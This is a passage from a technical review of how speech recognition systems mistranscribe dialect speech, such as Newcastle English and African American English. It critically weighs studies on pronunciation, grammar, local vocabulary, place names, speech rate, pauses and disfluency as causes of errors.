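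The new study used 48 recordings with 83 speakers. Two trained phoneticians listened to the speech, compared it with the speech recognition output and sorted the errors by cause. They coded a first batch separately, settled their disagreements and then divided the rest between them. The final count was 3,005 errors.

| Type of error | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | 1,826 | 60.8% | "bikes" → "backs" |
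| Vocabulary | 590 | 19.6% | errors on "aye" or "Gateshead" |
| Standardisation | 294 | 9.8% | "wor" → "our" |
| Grammar | 235 | 7.8% | "me night" → "midnight" |
| Missing plural "-s" | 39 | 1.3% | "flats" → "flat" |
| Spelling | 21 | 0.7% | "maths" → "math" |

"Standardisation" means that the recogniser replaced a local form with a standard one but kept the meaning. Most of these cases involve pronouns, verbs and other grammatical words, so grammar's real share is closer to 16% than 8%.

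Of the pronunciation errors, 721 came from vowel quality. The vowel of "like" caused the most, partly because it has several local forms. One form led to "like" being transcribed as "lake", another to "mind" as "mean", and a third to "wife's" as "was". Serditova and Tang traced another 403 errors to the vowels of "say" and "coat", which often lose or change their glide in Newcastle.

Consonants cause errors too. Newcastle speakers often pronounce "p", "t" and "k" between vowels with a catch in the throat. This accounted for most of a further 414 errors, including "skipping" recognised as "skiing" and "Saturday" as "Sunday". *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Feng, Kudina and colleagues, 2021) likewise links errors in Dutch to a consonant that southerners pronounce differently from the standard.

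Rev AI turned "say" into "see" 36 times, but it also turned "see" into "say" 17 times, which a simple vowel shift would not predict. The two vowels probably overlap for this recogniser when the speaker is from Newcastle, so small differences between utterances can determine which word it outputs.

### Measuring the vowels

Coders who know that the output was "see" may be more inclined to notice a Newcastle vowel in "say". To check the coders' judgements, Serditova and Tang traced F1 and F2 through 1,030 "say" vowels and 827 "coat" vowels. The recordings came from 12 speakers with many, few or an average number of errors on words with these vowels.

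The recogniser made one error on the speech of an older woman, who had clear glides in both vowels, much like a standard speaker's. It made 15 errors on a man of the same age and 12 on a woman of that age recorded together with him. Their vowels drifted towards the centre of the map instead of gliding up, and the man's "coat" vowel hardly moved.

The pattern fits the mechanism, but the evidence is thin. Serditova and Tang compared plots of individual speakers and did not report a statistical test across all 12. Of two women with similar backgrounds and fairly similar glides, one had one error and the other had five. The error figures are also raw counts, so a person who used more of these words had more chances to be mistranscribed. A more direct test would compare the "say" vowels that Rev AI got wrong with those it got right for the same speaker.

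### Sex, age and class in Newcastle

Men accounted for 57.4% of the coded errors and women for 42.6%. By age, speakers aged 61 to 90 had the largest share (31.4%), followed by those aged 16 to 20 (26.3%), 41 to 60 (24.4%) and 21 to 40 (18%). By socioeconomic group, students accounted for 28.4% of the errors, working-class speakers for 25.5%, middle-class speakers for 19.3% and retired people for 18.4%.

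These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because a group's share of the errors depends on how many people are in it and how much they talked. Serditova and Tang also fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual speakers. Age and socioeconomic status did not significantly predict errors in this model, and neither did sex overall. Men did have significantly more vocabulary errors, with a predicted 9.1 per speaker against 5.3 for women, but the predicted numbers of pronunciation errors were almost the same, at 24.6 for men and 23.1 for women.

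Serditova and Tang attribute the men's results to men's greater use of non-standard forms, which sociolinguists have found in many communities. The model supports this explanation for local words but not for pronunciation. They also point out that the class groups were unequal in size, which makes a real difference harder to detect. The categories are also a problem because "student" and "retired" describe stages of life, and both groups presumably include people from working-class and middle-class families. The study therefore can't show whether class affects errors in Newcastle.

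### Eleven features in the Pacific Northwest

In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues listed eleven pronunciation features in advance and checked whether errors occurred where speakers used them, rather than starting from the errors and looking for causes.

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Keeping two vowels apart that many Americans merge | "cot" and "caught" differ |
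| Merging two vowels before "n" or "m" | "pen" like "pin" |
| Losing a glide | "time" like "tahm" |
| Dropping "r" after a vowel | "car" like "cah" |
| "d" or "t" for "th" | "this" like "dis" |
| "f" or "v" for "th" | "with" like "wiff" |
| Shortening a final consonant cluster | "test" like "tess" |
| Unvoiced final consonant | "had" like "hat" |
| Final "t" or "d" reduced to a catch in the throat, or lost | "side" like "sigh" |
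| Merging back vowels before "l" | "fool" like "full" |
| Merging front vowels before "l" | "feel" like "fill" |

Researchers tested 16 people from four groups in Washington State on the 2022 versions of systems from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM. The average WER was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama Nation and 23% for Mexican Americans. Only the first two figures are directly comparable because, according to Scott's thesis, which reports the same feature counts, the Yakama and Mexican American speakers read a different list of words.

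Scott and colleagues conclude that pronunciation is the main source of the gap, and that the "cot" and "pen" vowels matter most for African American speakers. Their counts are too small to support these conclusions. The thesis covers ten of the eleven features, and the speakers used only four of them. On Apple's system, the features coincided with 42 of 8,358 errors, or 0.5%. For "cot" and "caught", the comparison between African American and white speakers is based on six errors versus five with Apple, and five versus one with Google.

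A different calculation from the same data supports their view better. African American speakers kept the "caught" vowel distinct 13 times, and Apple's system got six of those words wrong (46%), compared with a word error rate of 24% for the group overall. White speakers kept it distinct 16 times, and the system got five of those words wrong (31%), compared with 14% overall. The feature roughly doubled the risk of an error in both groups, if such small numbers can be trusted, but it was too rare to explain much of the total.

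Scott and colleagues also scored the outputs by individual sounds instead of whole words, and the error rates fell by 42 to 54%. They take this to confirm that the fault lies in matching sounds. But scoring by sounds gives partial credit to any wrong word that shares a few sounds with the right one, so the rate would fall whatever had caused the errors. The 16 speakers were reading aloud, which may be why so few of the features appeared, and both the paper and the thesis recommend repeating the analysis on conversation.

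### Regional gaps beside ethnic ones

A phoneme recogniser outputs phonetic symbols instead of spelled words, so researchers can use it to study sound without the usual choice between words. In *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026) tested two phoneme recognisers, ZIPA and WhisperIPA, on read speech from six dialect regions of the United States. The regional speakers were all native speakers of American English and could be of any ethnic group.

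Error rates hardly differed between regions. The largest gap between any two was 1.1 percentage points for ZIPA and 1.7 for WhisperIPA. Both models had their highest error rate in the South, as expected from the vowel shift, but most of the differences between regions were not statistically significant.

Two other groups in the same data, labeled "Latino" and "Asian", had error rates 2.9 to 8.6 points higher than the regional groups. The labels are misleading because these speakers had learned English as a second language. The gap is between native and non-native accents, so it is not evidence about native English speakers of Latino or Asian descent.

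Saha and colleagues compared ethnic groups in a collection of international accents of English. ZIPA's error rate was 7.4 points higher for Black speakers than for white speakers. WhisperIPA's gap was similar, at 8.5 points, but not significant. The ethnic groups had between 6 and 23 members. Ethnicity also goes together with country in an international collection, so these figures don't measure the gap within the United States. Among American speakers, Chang and colleagues found an overall gap of 12.5 points between Black and white speakers, larger than any regional difference within either group, though the white speakers had better recordings.

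Regional gaps thus look smaller than ethnic ones, but Saha and colleagues' figures probably understate the regional gaps in everyday speech, because their speakers were reading and each region combines cities with countryside. Their scoring could also penalise a recogniser for correctly writing "tahm" for a southerner's "time", because software generated the reference transcripts from the spelling, using standard pronunciations. When they rescored the results with a measure that accepts similar sounds, the largest regional gap fell to 1.2 points, but the non-native speakers were still 1.8 to 4.8 points behind.

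### Does pronunciation explain most errors?

Serditova and Tang's figure of 61% is the best-documented support for the claim that pronunciation causes errors. However, their count of 3,005 Rev AI errors includes only "dialectally meaningful" ones, meaning those that the coders could confidently link to a known feature of Newcastle speech. The coders left out errors caused by noise or overlapping speech, and any they could not classify.

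By a rough calculation, the coded errors must be only a small share of those in the full recordings. They come to 36 per speaker, and at a WER of 32%, Rev AI makes that many in about 113 words, or less than a minute of talk. The average recording in the corpus lasts about 44 minutes, so the coders either worked on short extracts or left out most of the errors.

If dialect accounted for half of all errors, pronunciation would account for about 30% of the total, not 61%. The rule may also overcount pronunciation relative to other causes. Almost every stressed word contains a vowel that linguists have described for Newcastle, so a wrong word can easily be counted as a pronunciation error, whereas a missing "the" cannot. Some wrong words are counted more than once. For example, the coders entered "queen" for "quaint" under both the vowel and the final "t" of "quaint". Without a comparison group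 from southern England, nobody can tell how many of the same mistakes Rev AI would have made regardless of accent.

Harrington and colleagues counted every error in their recordings from Leicester and Bradford, whether dialectal or not. Of the 1,341 errors, 59% were substitutions, 37% deletions and 4% insertions. Among the substitutions, 31.5% had little or no resemblance to what the speaker had said, so about 40% of all errors were wrong words that sounded at least somewhat like the right ones.

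Accent explains only part of this 40%, which also includes 38 cases in which the two words sound identical, such as "brakes" and "breaks", and others in which the speaker shortened a pronoun to almost nothing, as people do in any accent. Some deletions, however, may also be due to pronunciation. In Newcastle, "forgot to tell" became "forgot tell" because of how the speaker pronounced the "t".

So pronunciation probably does not explain most errors in ordinary conversation. It may explain most of the difference in error rates between speakers, because everyone's transcripts lose small words and hesitations, while only some speakers have vowels that the recogniser misidentifies. This fits an earlier comparison by Harrington, in which most errors for West Yorkshire speakers were substitutions, often with a similar sound, while most errors for speakers of Standard Southern British English were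 deletions.

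## How grammar and local vocabulary cause errors

Grammar can cause an error even when every sound is clear, because a recogniser also uses the probability of each string of words, which it learns mostly from text in standard varieties. When an AAE speaker says "he a pastor", one possible transcript is "he's a pastor", which differs by only a short "s" and had a much lower perplexity in the 2020 study. If the audio matches the spoken words only slightly better, the recogniser can still choose the more familiar wording and add a verb the speaker didn't say.

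How strongly a language model favours the standard form depends on the phrase. Koenecke and colleagues found that "where they from" had a perplexity of 570, against 20 for "where are they from". "We able to fight for the cause" had a perplexity of 54, against 51 with "we're". A recogniser with a similar language model would be much more likely to add the verb to the question than to the statement.

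### Rewriting dialect as standard grammar

Serditova, Tang and Steffens (2025) found in *Automatic Speech Recognition Biases in Newcastle English* that the recogniser Rev AI wrote "my dad" for "me dad", "himself" for "hisself" and "four months" for "four month". In the Leicester and Bradford recordings, CrisperWhisper changed "they was" to "they were". None of these changes alters the meaning. But Harrington and colleagues judged that only 11.5% of the substitutions in their recordings kept the meaning, so changes like these explain few of the errors there.

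Unfamiliar grammar can also cause transcription errors. One man said "I were like", which introduces speech or thought, and then "just messing about". CrisperWhisper transcribed this as "I don't like just messing about".

Speech recognition systems can preserve dialect grammar instead of rewriting it in the standard language. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025) compares the output of Whisper large-v3 with two human transcripts, one in dialect and one in standard German. Where the two transcripts differed in grammar, Whisper often kept the dialect construction.

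If a speaker says "me dad" and the system writes "my dad", the purpose of the transcript determines whether this is an error. Someone reading the minutes of a meeting loses nothing and may prefer the standard form. A linguist loses the dialect form they wanted to study, and a witness may object to a record of words they never used.

Some dialect grammar has no standard equivalent of the same length, and rewriting it in standard English changes the meaning for every reader. In African American English (AAE), "I be in my office by 7:30" means that the speaker is usually there by then, while "I'll be in my office by 7:30" refers to one future day.

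Human transcribers also rewrite dialect. The transcription company Rev tells its staff to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". These two instructions conflict when the speaker uses AAE, since schools often teach that AAE grammar is incorrect. Heuser and colleagues suspect that Rev's transcribers tend to standardise and that the company's recogniser, which was trained on their transcripts, does the same. Rev makes Rev AI, the system used in the Newcastle studies.

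The evidence that Rev's recogniser copied its transcribers' habits is mixed. Grammar made up nearly the same share of the differences between Rev's human and machine transcripts as of the differences between either one and the linguists' version. If the recogniser had simply copied those habits, grammar's share of the differences between the human and machine transcripts should have been smaller. Heuser and colleagues suggest letting customers choose whether to keep dialect grammar or convert it.

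### How transcription rules decide the score

A recogniser's score on dialect grammar depends on what the reference transcript contains. In the *CORAAL User Guide*, Kendall and Farrington (2018) explain that their transcribers wrote grammar as spoken but used standard spellings whatever the pronunciation. The transcripts therefore have "so she run over to her bag" and "they kids", but "test" where the speaker said "tes'". The table compares these rules with a transcript edited into standard English.

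| Speaker says | Recogniser writes | Under CORAAL's rules | Against a tidied transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| "he a pastor" | he a pastor | correct | error |
| "he a pastor" | he's a pastor | error | correct |
| "tes'" | tes | error | error |
| "tes'" | test | correct | correct |

To score well on CORAAL, a system has to reproduce the speaker's grammar exactly but use standard spelling regardless of pronunciation. It will lose points for writing "test" as "tes'" if it follows the sound too closely, and for changing "he a pastor" to "he is a pastor" if it favours standard wording.

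The line between grammar and pronunciation is partly a convention. A speaker who says "the boy name Bill" may have left off the past-tense ending or just dropped a final "d", as many people do in quick speech. CORAAL's transcribers use the standard spelling in doubtful cases, so they write "named". Some features that a grammarian would count as grammar are therefore missing from the transcripts.

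### Habitual "be"

The "be" in "I be in my office" is called habitual "be". Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared 376 examples of it in CORAAL with 2,974 other uses of "be", such as "he wanted to be a lawyer". Google's recogniser got 33% of the habitual examples and 72% of the others right. DeepSpeech, an open system, got 8% and 39% right. The word sounds the same in both uses, so its pronunciation can hardly explain the difference.

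Martin and Tang also gave the systems the speaker's whole turn instead of a single utterance. With more context, Google's accuracy rose to 77% on ordinary "be" but fell to 29% on habitual "be". Context may have shifted Google's output towards standard grammar, but DeepSpeech improved on both uses of "be".

Error rates were also higher for words next to habitual "be". In single utterances, Google's WER on the words before it was 55%, compared with 37% before other uses of "be". Martin and Tang describe a "domino effect", in which one wrong word makes the next more likely to be wrong. For example, a system that transcribes "melting" as "cooking" may then transcribe "ice" as "rice". Both recognisers are long out of date, but later researchers could test for the domino effect.

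### Missing verbs and dropped consonants

If one recognition error makes others more likely, a dialect feature might cause more errors when another dialect feature is nearby. Mojarad and Tang tested this with one grammatical feature and one pronunciation feature.

The grammatical feature is the null copula, the absence of "is" or "are" in sentences such as "she happy" or "they walking too fast". AAE allows it only in the present tense, and only where standard English allows a contraction such as "she's". The pronunciation feature is consonant cluster reduction, the loss of the last consonant when a word ends in two, as in "tes'" for "test" or "col'" for "cold". Speakers of many varieties, including standard English, do this at different rates.

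Mojarad and Tang took 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers from all eight CORAAL sites. An utterance here is a stretch of speech between two pauses. They sorted the utterances into three sets:

- 4,891 had at least one word ending in a consonant cluster, whole or reduced, and no place for "is" or "are".
- 2,706 had a place for "is" or "are", filled or empty, and no such cluster.
- 2,439 had both.

The first two sets show the effect of each feature alone, and the third shows whether each makes the other's effect worse. People checked every missing verb, but for the consonants, Mojarad and Tang used software that compared each word with its full and shortened pronunciations and picked the closer one.

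The study tested five open systems on the recordings. Two are built with Kaldi, a toolkit for pipelines with separate acoustic and language models. One of these was trained on 250 hours of speech and the other on 2,500. Two more are versions of wav2vec 2.0 without a language model, and the fifth is the smallest English-only Whisper model.

| System | Overall WER | Odds of getting the word right, full against dropped consonant | Extra WER with a dropped consonant | Extra WER with a missing "is" or "are" |
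|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, 250 hours | 56.4% | 2.14 to 1 | 1.3 points | 9.7 points |
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours | 55.3% | 2.16 to 1 | 0.6 points | 13.6 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 47.9% | 1.93 to 1 | 3.2 points | 11.1 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.1% | 1.56 to 1 | 1.4 points | 13.0 points |
| Whisper tiny | 28.5% | 1.23 to 1 | 2.7 points | 11.7 points |

A dropped consonant mainly makes its own word harder to recognize and hardly affects the rest of the utterance. An odds ratio of 2.16 means that a system that gets 60% of the fully pronounced words right would get about 41% of the shortened ones right. The WER figures for dropped consonants slightly overstate even the small effect on the utterance, because an utterance with three such words counts three times. When Mojarad and Tang counted each utterance once, the effect remained statistically significant only for wav2vec 2.0 large, at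 2.9 points.

A missing verb increases errors far more, and it does so in every system. In both pairs of models, the larger model made fewer errors overall, but a missing verb increased its errors slightly more than the smaller model's. Two pairs are too few to rule out that scale helps with missing verbs, but these results show no sign that it does.

### Do the two effects compound?

The effects of the two features on word error rate (WER) appear to add up. Allowing the features to reinforce each other did not improve the statistical model for any of the five systems. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the combined effect could be up to about 4 points larger than the sum of the separate effects, or up to about 8 points smaller.

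Since dropped consonants barely change the WER of an utterance, a missing verb had little effect to amplify. A more informative measure was whether the system correctly recognized the word with the consonant cluster. A missing verb elsewhere in the utterance lowered the odds of this in all five systems, and a dropped consonant lowered them in four, but again neither feature increased the other's effect. The one exception in 30 such tests was wav2vec 2.0 large before verbs in "-ing", and one or two exceptions would be expected by chance.

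### How far to trust the two figures

Mojarad and Tang did not examine what the systems wrote where the verb was missing. This matters because the utterances were short, and adding a single "is" to an utterance of eight words raises its WER by 12.5 points. A recogniser that turned every "she happy" into "she's happy" and got everything else right would therefore show about the same penalty as the one they measured, yet a reader who wanted standard English would see no error in its output. The systems were also less accurate on other words, which suggests that inserted verbs do not explain the whole penalty, but it does not show how much they leave unexplained.

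Part of the penalty may come from differences between the recordings. In the set with both features, most of the utterances that included "is" or "are" came from the recent Washington interviews, which were digital, while many utterances without the verb came from older tapes. None of the models adjusts for site.

The figure for dropped consonants is weak for a different reason. Two human coders agreed on whether a consonant was missing in only 60% of 2,714 words. Their kappa was 0.18, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The software's kappa was 0.29 with one coder and 0.06 with the other. Random mislabelling makes the two groups of words look more alike, so the true effect could well be larger than 3 points. For wav2vec 2.0, however, scoring raises the measured effect, because the model often seems to write "tes" when a speaker says "tes'", and this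 counts as an error.

The systems are also weak by current standards. Four of the five got more than 40% of the words wrong, and the fifth is a very small Whisper model. Larger Whisper models, and recent recognisers built around a large language model, may handle a missing verb better, or they may insert the verb more often.

### Was grammar the main cause after all?

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues concluded that grammar did not explain the gap between Black and white speakers. That finding is compatible with a penalty of 10 to 14 points for one missing verb, because features of AAE grammar were uncommon in their sample. The 150 snippets coded for dialect averaged 47 words, with 3.5 features of AAE pronunciation but only 0.5 of AAE grammar.

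The illustrative calculation below assumes that every grammatical feature adds as much error as a missing verb, that every pronunciation feature adds as much as a dropped consonant, and that the utterances in Mojarad and Tang's study were ten words long. The increases of 12 and 2 points are rounded from their results.

| | Grammar | Pronunciation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra WER in a ten-word utterance | 12 points | 2 points |
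| Extra errors per feature | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Features per 47-word snippet | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Extra errors per snippet | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Extra WER in the snippet | 1.3 points | 1.5 points |

A grammatical feature adds six times as much error when it occurs but occurs one-seventh as often, so the two contribute about equally to the total. The assumed length of ten words affects both columns equally, so it does not change the comparison.

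Both contributions are also small, totaling less than 3 points compared with a gap of 16 points in 2020. Other features of pronunciation, such as vowels, presumably cause more errors than dropped consonants, and differences in recording may account for some of the rest. Koenecke and colleagues were therefore probably right that grammar was not the main cause. Their evidence does not rule out a smaller effect, though, and grammar could matter a good deal for a speaker who often leaves out "is" and "are".

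### "Yous" and "wor" in Newcastle

British dialects have grammatical words that standard English lacks. In Newcastle, "yous" is the plural of "you", and "wor" means "our". Serditova, Tang and Steffens had two phoneticians sort 1,076 dialect errors in transcripts of 32 speakers. Only about 57 of these were errors of grammar, and "yous", "wor" and "me" for "my" caused roughly 17 of them. Local verbs such as "gan" ("go") and "divn't" ("don't") caused slightly more. The speech recogniser, Rev AI, often left these verbs out or replaced them with similar words such as "gone" or "didn't".

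The researchers then used a script to find every misrecognised "yous" and "wor" in the whole corpus of 160 speakers. Accuracy for "yous" was low overall, and neither age nor gender made a significant difference. For "wor", the odds of being recognised correctly were about six times as high for speakers aged 21 to 40 as for those aged 16 to 20.

Serditova and colleagues explain the result for "wor" by age grading, people's tendency to use fewer local forms during their working lives than in youth or retirement. The explanation doesn't fit well. The model scores each spoken "wor", so saying it less often should not make it easier to recognise. The estimate for speakers over 60 was also higher than for those aged 21 to 40, although it was too uncertain to be significant.

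The paper is also unclear about what counted as success. It describes the two possible outcomes as the standardised form and an incorrect output, which suggests that transcribing "wor" as "our" counted as correct, but elsewhere it calls that replacement a standardisation error. It gives no percentages for either word, so it is better evidence that these pronouns cause errors than of how often they do.

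### Local words

A recogniser can get a local word wrong because the word was rare or absent in its training data, or because it resembles a more common word. Rev AI often transcribed "nowt" ("nothing") as "now" or "no", and "owt" ("anything") as "out". It also had trouble with "canny", a word of general approval, and "geet", which means "very". Two men in the Newcastle sample said "aye" repeatedly, and Rev AI got it wrong every time. The researchers left "aye" out of one comparison because these two speakers would have distorted the results.

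The German study most clearly measures how unfamiliar words affect accuracy. Whisper large-v3 got 86% of words right where the dialect and standard transcripts had the same word, and 75% where the words differed only in pronunciation or endings. Where the dialect used a different word altogether, it got 63% wrong. By these figures, the system is much more likely to get a local word wrong than a local form of a shared word.

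The 2020 study found, however, that words outside a recogniser's vocabulary are rare in interviews. Even if every word that never appeared in Google's output had caused an error, that would have added only about 1.3 points to the Black speakers' WER and 1.4 to the white speakers'. These figures exclude errors on words such as "canny", which a system may have in its vocabulary but treat as unlikely in the local sense.

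### Place names

CrisperWhisper got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13. It could produce both names, so the failures cannot be due to their absence from its vocabulary. It transcribed "Bradford" as "Brazil", "Baffin" and "profile" on different occasions. It may do worse on the names of smaller places. "Barnoldswick", a town in Lancashire, became "battles were considered", and "Eccleshill", a part of Bradford, became "a cool little", though these are single examples and do not establish an error rate.

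Place names, people's names and religious terms made up 7.4% of the substitutions in these recordings. In the American interviews, the systems had difficulty with "Tarboro", a town near Princeville, and "Yurok", the name of a Native American people in northern California. They also regularly wrote "humble" for "Humboldt". When Koenecke and colleagues removed all snippets containing difficult place names, their results barely changed.

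Errors in place names add little to the word error rate, but a single one can make an address or a witness statement wrong. These errors are also easy to miss. Harrington and colleagues cite a pilot study in which fewer than half of the people checking transcripts corrected the wrong place names.

A recogniser does better when its language model fits the speaker's location. In *Improving Speech Recognition Accuracy of Local POI Using Geographical Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built language models for different areas of China and chose one according to where the user was. These models and an acoustic model adapted to regional accents together cut character errors in voice searches on Tencent's map service by more than 18.7%. The adapted acoustic model alone cut errors by 6.5 to 10.1%, but that was measured on a different test, so it is uncertain how much of the combined improvement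 came from modelling local names.

### Farm and trade words

Words for crops, tools and jobs probably cause errors in the same way as place names, since they are common in one area or occupation and rare in general text. None of these studies scores them separately. CORAAL's list of dialect words includes "'bacca", the Princeville form of "tobacco", but the researchers who tested recognisers on the town's interviews did not report how often it was transcribed correctly. Interviews about childhood and neighbourhood may contain less of this vocabulary than a conversation between two farmers, so the low share of unknown words in the 2020 study may not hold for talk at work.

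## How pace, pauses and disfluency cause errors

In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition performance*, Wormald and Harrington (2026) tested CrisperWhisper on five minutes of talk from each of the thirteen men from Leicester and Bradford. The word error rate (WER) ranged from 3.1% to 32.4%, with nine of the men between about 6% and 8.5%. The man with the highest rate, whom they call Matthew, accounts for 399 of the 1,341 errors, or 30%. Without him, the average would fall from about 10% to about 8%.

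Accent explains some of the range. Jake, a Bradford man with a WER above 14%, often reduced "the" to almost nothing and had steady vowels where standard English has glides. But Wormald and Harrington attribute much of Matthew's error rate to how he timed and articulated his speech, which people might loosely call a lack of fluency.

### What fluency can mean

"Fluency" can refer to speech rate, pausing, disfluency, or skill in a second language or in reading aloud. Speech rate is usually measured in syllables per second. Phoneticians call it the speaking rate if they include pauses and the articulation rate if they leave them out. Disfluencies are repetitions, restarts, unfinished words and fillers such as "um".

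Pace, pauses and disfluency do not measure intelligence or how well someone knows their own dialect. A person may pause to choose words carefully. Someone who talks easily in a local dialect may stumble over a printed text because they would never phrase it that way.

Measurements of pace are not always comparable between studies. The shortest silence that counts as a pause ranges from 100 to 300 milliseconds across studies. Some researchers also count the syllables a word has in the dictionary, so "support" counts as two even if the speaker says "sport". People who drop syllables then appear to talk faster.

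### Fast speech

Fast speech gives a recogniser less sound per syllable. Recognisers analyse sound in 10-millisecond slices. A syllable lasts about 21 slices at 4.8 syllables per second, the slowest rate among the thirteen men, and about 16 at 6.4, the fastest. Fast talkers may also merge neighbouring sounds, move their vowels towards the centre of the mouth and skip weak syllables.

*Which words are hard to recognize?* (Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning, 2010) examined two of the best research systems of their day on 72 telephone conversations. The systems had WERs of 18.8% and 17.0%, and both made many more errors when people spoke fast. But in a statistical model that combined all the measurements, the duration of the individual word mattered far more than the pace of the whole utterance. Words that lasted somewhat longer than average had the fewest errors. Words were also hard to recognise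 if they were unlikely in context, or if a similar-sounding word was about equally likely, as "see" is in "you can say that".

Differences in articulation help to explain why Matthew, at 6.0 syllables per second, had the highest error rate of the thirteen speakers while Nihal, at 5.7, had the lowest. Nihal made the same movements as a slower speaker, only faster. Matthew left out or blurred many sounds, and his tongue and lips often stopped short of their usual positions. The slowest speaker also had a fairly accurate transcript. No single feature rose steadily with the number of errors across the group, and Wormald and Harrington conclude that a combination of features can explain a high error rate but cannot predict one.

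Yet they also call Matthew's result "completely predictable", which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Wormald rated the men's articulation habits by ear, and it is easy to find something unusual about the person with the most errors among thirteen.

### Pace and accent in five British varieties

In a 2023 conference paper, *Biases and Speech-to-Text Efficacy for British English Varieties*, Hung, Cardoso and colleagues tried to separate pace from accent. Ten men, two for each of five varieties, performed the same scripted answers to 15 interview questions, and the researchers ran the recordings through Google's recogniser. They measured pace by the average length of a speech sound, so a low figure means fast speech.

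| Variety | Average sound length, two speakers | WER, same two speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Urban West Yorkshire | 72 and 72 ms | 9% and 10% |
| General Northern | 71 and 63 ms | 11% and 18% |
| Received Pronunciation | 70 and 68 ms | 16% and 18% |
| Estuary (south-east England) | 69 and 67 ms | 12% and 22% |
| Multicultural London | 64 and 62 ms | 15% and 31% |

Faster speakers generally had more errors. The correlation between sound length and WER in these figures is −0.78, or −0.67 without the fastest man.

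According to the abstract, the recogniser did better on the higher-status varieties at similar speeds, and slower speech did not consistently help speakers of marginalised ones. The table gives little support to either claim. Hung and colleagues class West Yorkshire, Estuary and Multicultural London as marginalised varieties. Speakers of these had an average error rate of 16.5%, against 15.8% for the other four men. The West Yorkshire speakers had the lowest error rates, although they used many local features.

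There is better evidence that accent matters within a variety. The two Estuary speakers talked at nearly the same pace, but the one with more accent features had an error rate ten points higher. None of the men slowed down on purpose, as people sometimes do when a system misunderstands them, so the study does not show whether slowing down would help.

### Uneven vowel lengths in AAE

People who talk at the same overall pace can still differ in rhythm. In 2023, Lai and Holliday, in *Exploring Sources of Racial Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested whether uneven vowel lengths go with errors in AAE. They recorded 20 Black high school students from Pennsylvania and 19 white adults from Pennsylvania and Tennessee, all reading the same paragraph, and transcribed the recordings with a commercial system, Deepgram. For each phrase they calculated

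VarcoV = 100 × (standard deviation of vowel lengths) / (mean vowel length)

A phrase whose vowels all last equally long scores 0. Dividing by the mean keeps fast and slow speakers comparable.

The students' WER was 8.4 points higher than the adults'. Phrases whose vowels varied more in length had more errors among the students but fewer among the white adults. Lai and Holliday recommend adding timing information to acoustic models.

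However, uneven vowels alone cannot explain the gap in error rates between the groups. The students' vowels were more even on average than the adults', so the students should have had the lower error rate. The groups also differed in age, and the researchers recorded the students at school and the adults online. Hesitations did not affect the result, because Lai and Holliday removed every phrase that contained one.

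### Pauses

Pauses can affect how software transcribes the words around them. Software often cuts long recordings at silences, so the words after a cut lose the context that came before. Goldwater and colleagues found more errors at the start of a speaker's turn, 21.0% against 18.2% overall in one system. Lost context is probably not the reason, because the difference remained after they allowed for how predictable each word was. They suggest that people may pronounce sounds more forcefully when they begin to speak.

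Silence can also cause encoder-decoder models such as Whisper to hallucinate. When the audio contains no speech, the decoder can continue from the text so far with plausible words that nobody said. Li and colleagues mention hallucinations as one way for WER to exceed 100%. They excluded the affected utterances from their comparison of meaning and did not examine whether pauses had caused the hallucinations.

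Pauses can also go with fewer errors. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, tested two of the smaller Whisper models on 83 older Americans reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. WER tended to fall by about two points for each standard deviation increase in a recording's share of silence. They describe the opposite pattern in one sentence of their discussion, but that contradicts their results.

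Speakers with dementia paused less than the others, and their word error rate averaged 32%, compared with about 12% for people without cognitive impairment. They also spoke more quietly, and both differences went with more errors. Pauses may help because people are supposed to stop briefly after saying "Alexa", which separates the name from the command. Pauses in the middle of a conversation could have quite different effects.

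### Repetitions and broken-off words

Disfluencies produce word sequences that are rare in the written text used to train language models. After "on the", a language model gives high probability to a noun or an adjective, but a speaker who restarts the phrase says "on" again. A word broken off midway is even harder to recognise, because the recogniser usually tries to match it to a complete word.

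To measure the effect, Goldwater and colleagues needed an error rate for individual words. They counted each substitution or deletion as an error for the word concerned and divided the error for each inserted word between its two neighbours.

| Position of the word | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Just before a broken-off word | 32.2% | 29.2% |
| Repeated, but not the last repetition | 28.4% | 28.6% |
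| Just before a filler | 16.7% | 15.9% |
| Last word of a repetition | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| All words | 18.2% | 17.0% |

In "on the on the rise", the first "on the" is more likely to be misrecognised than an average word, and the second is less likely. People tend to draw out words near a repetition or filler, which makes them easier to recognise. When the researchers allowed for how long each word lasted, the last repetition no longer had an advantage, and words before fillers had a higher risk of error. The most harmful kind of disfluency multiplied the odds of an error by 3.7.

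In both systems, the error rate was about three points higher for men than for women. Most of this difference disappeared once the model included disfluency, word length and the other factors. Goldwater and colleagues could not explain the large differences that remained between individuals.

CrisperWhisper is designed to transcribe disfluencies, but it handles some kinds much better than others. Wormald and Harrington found that it correctly transcribed 93% of fillers and 73 to 78% of repeated or interrupted phrases, but only 30 to 56% of disfluencies within or between single words. The most disfluent man, with 111 disfluencies in five minutes, had an average error rate because most of his were fillers. Matthew had the second-highest number, and most of his involved single words. However, another man had about as many single-word disfluencies as Matthew and was not among the three with the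 worst transcripts.

Hesitations and short words also cause recognition errors in second-language speech. *The Impact of ASR on the Automatic Analysis of Linguistic Complexity* (2021) reports WERs of 17 to 18% for learners of English, with most of the errors on fillers and short grammatical words such as "a" and "the". WERs for individual learners ranged from about 10% to 30%.

### Scoring a repetition

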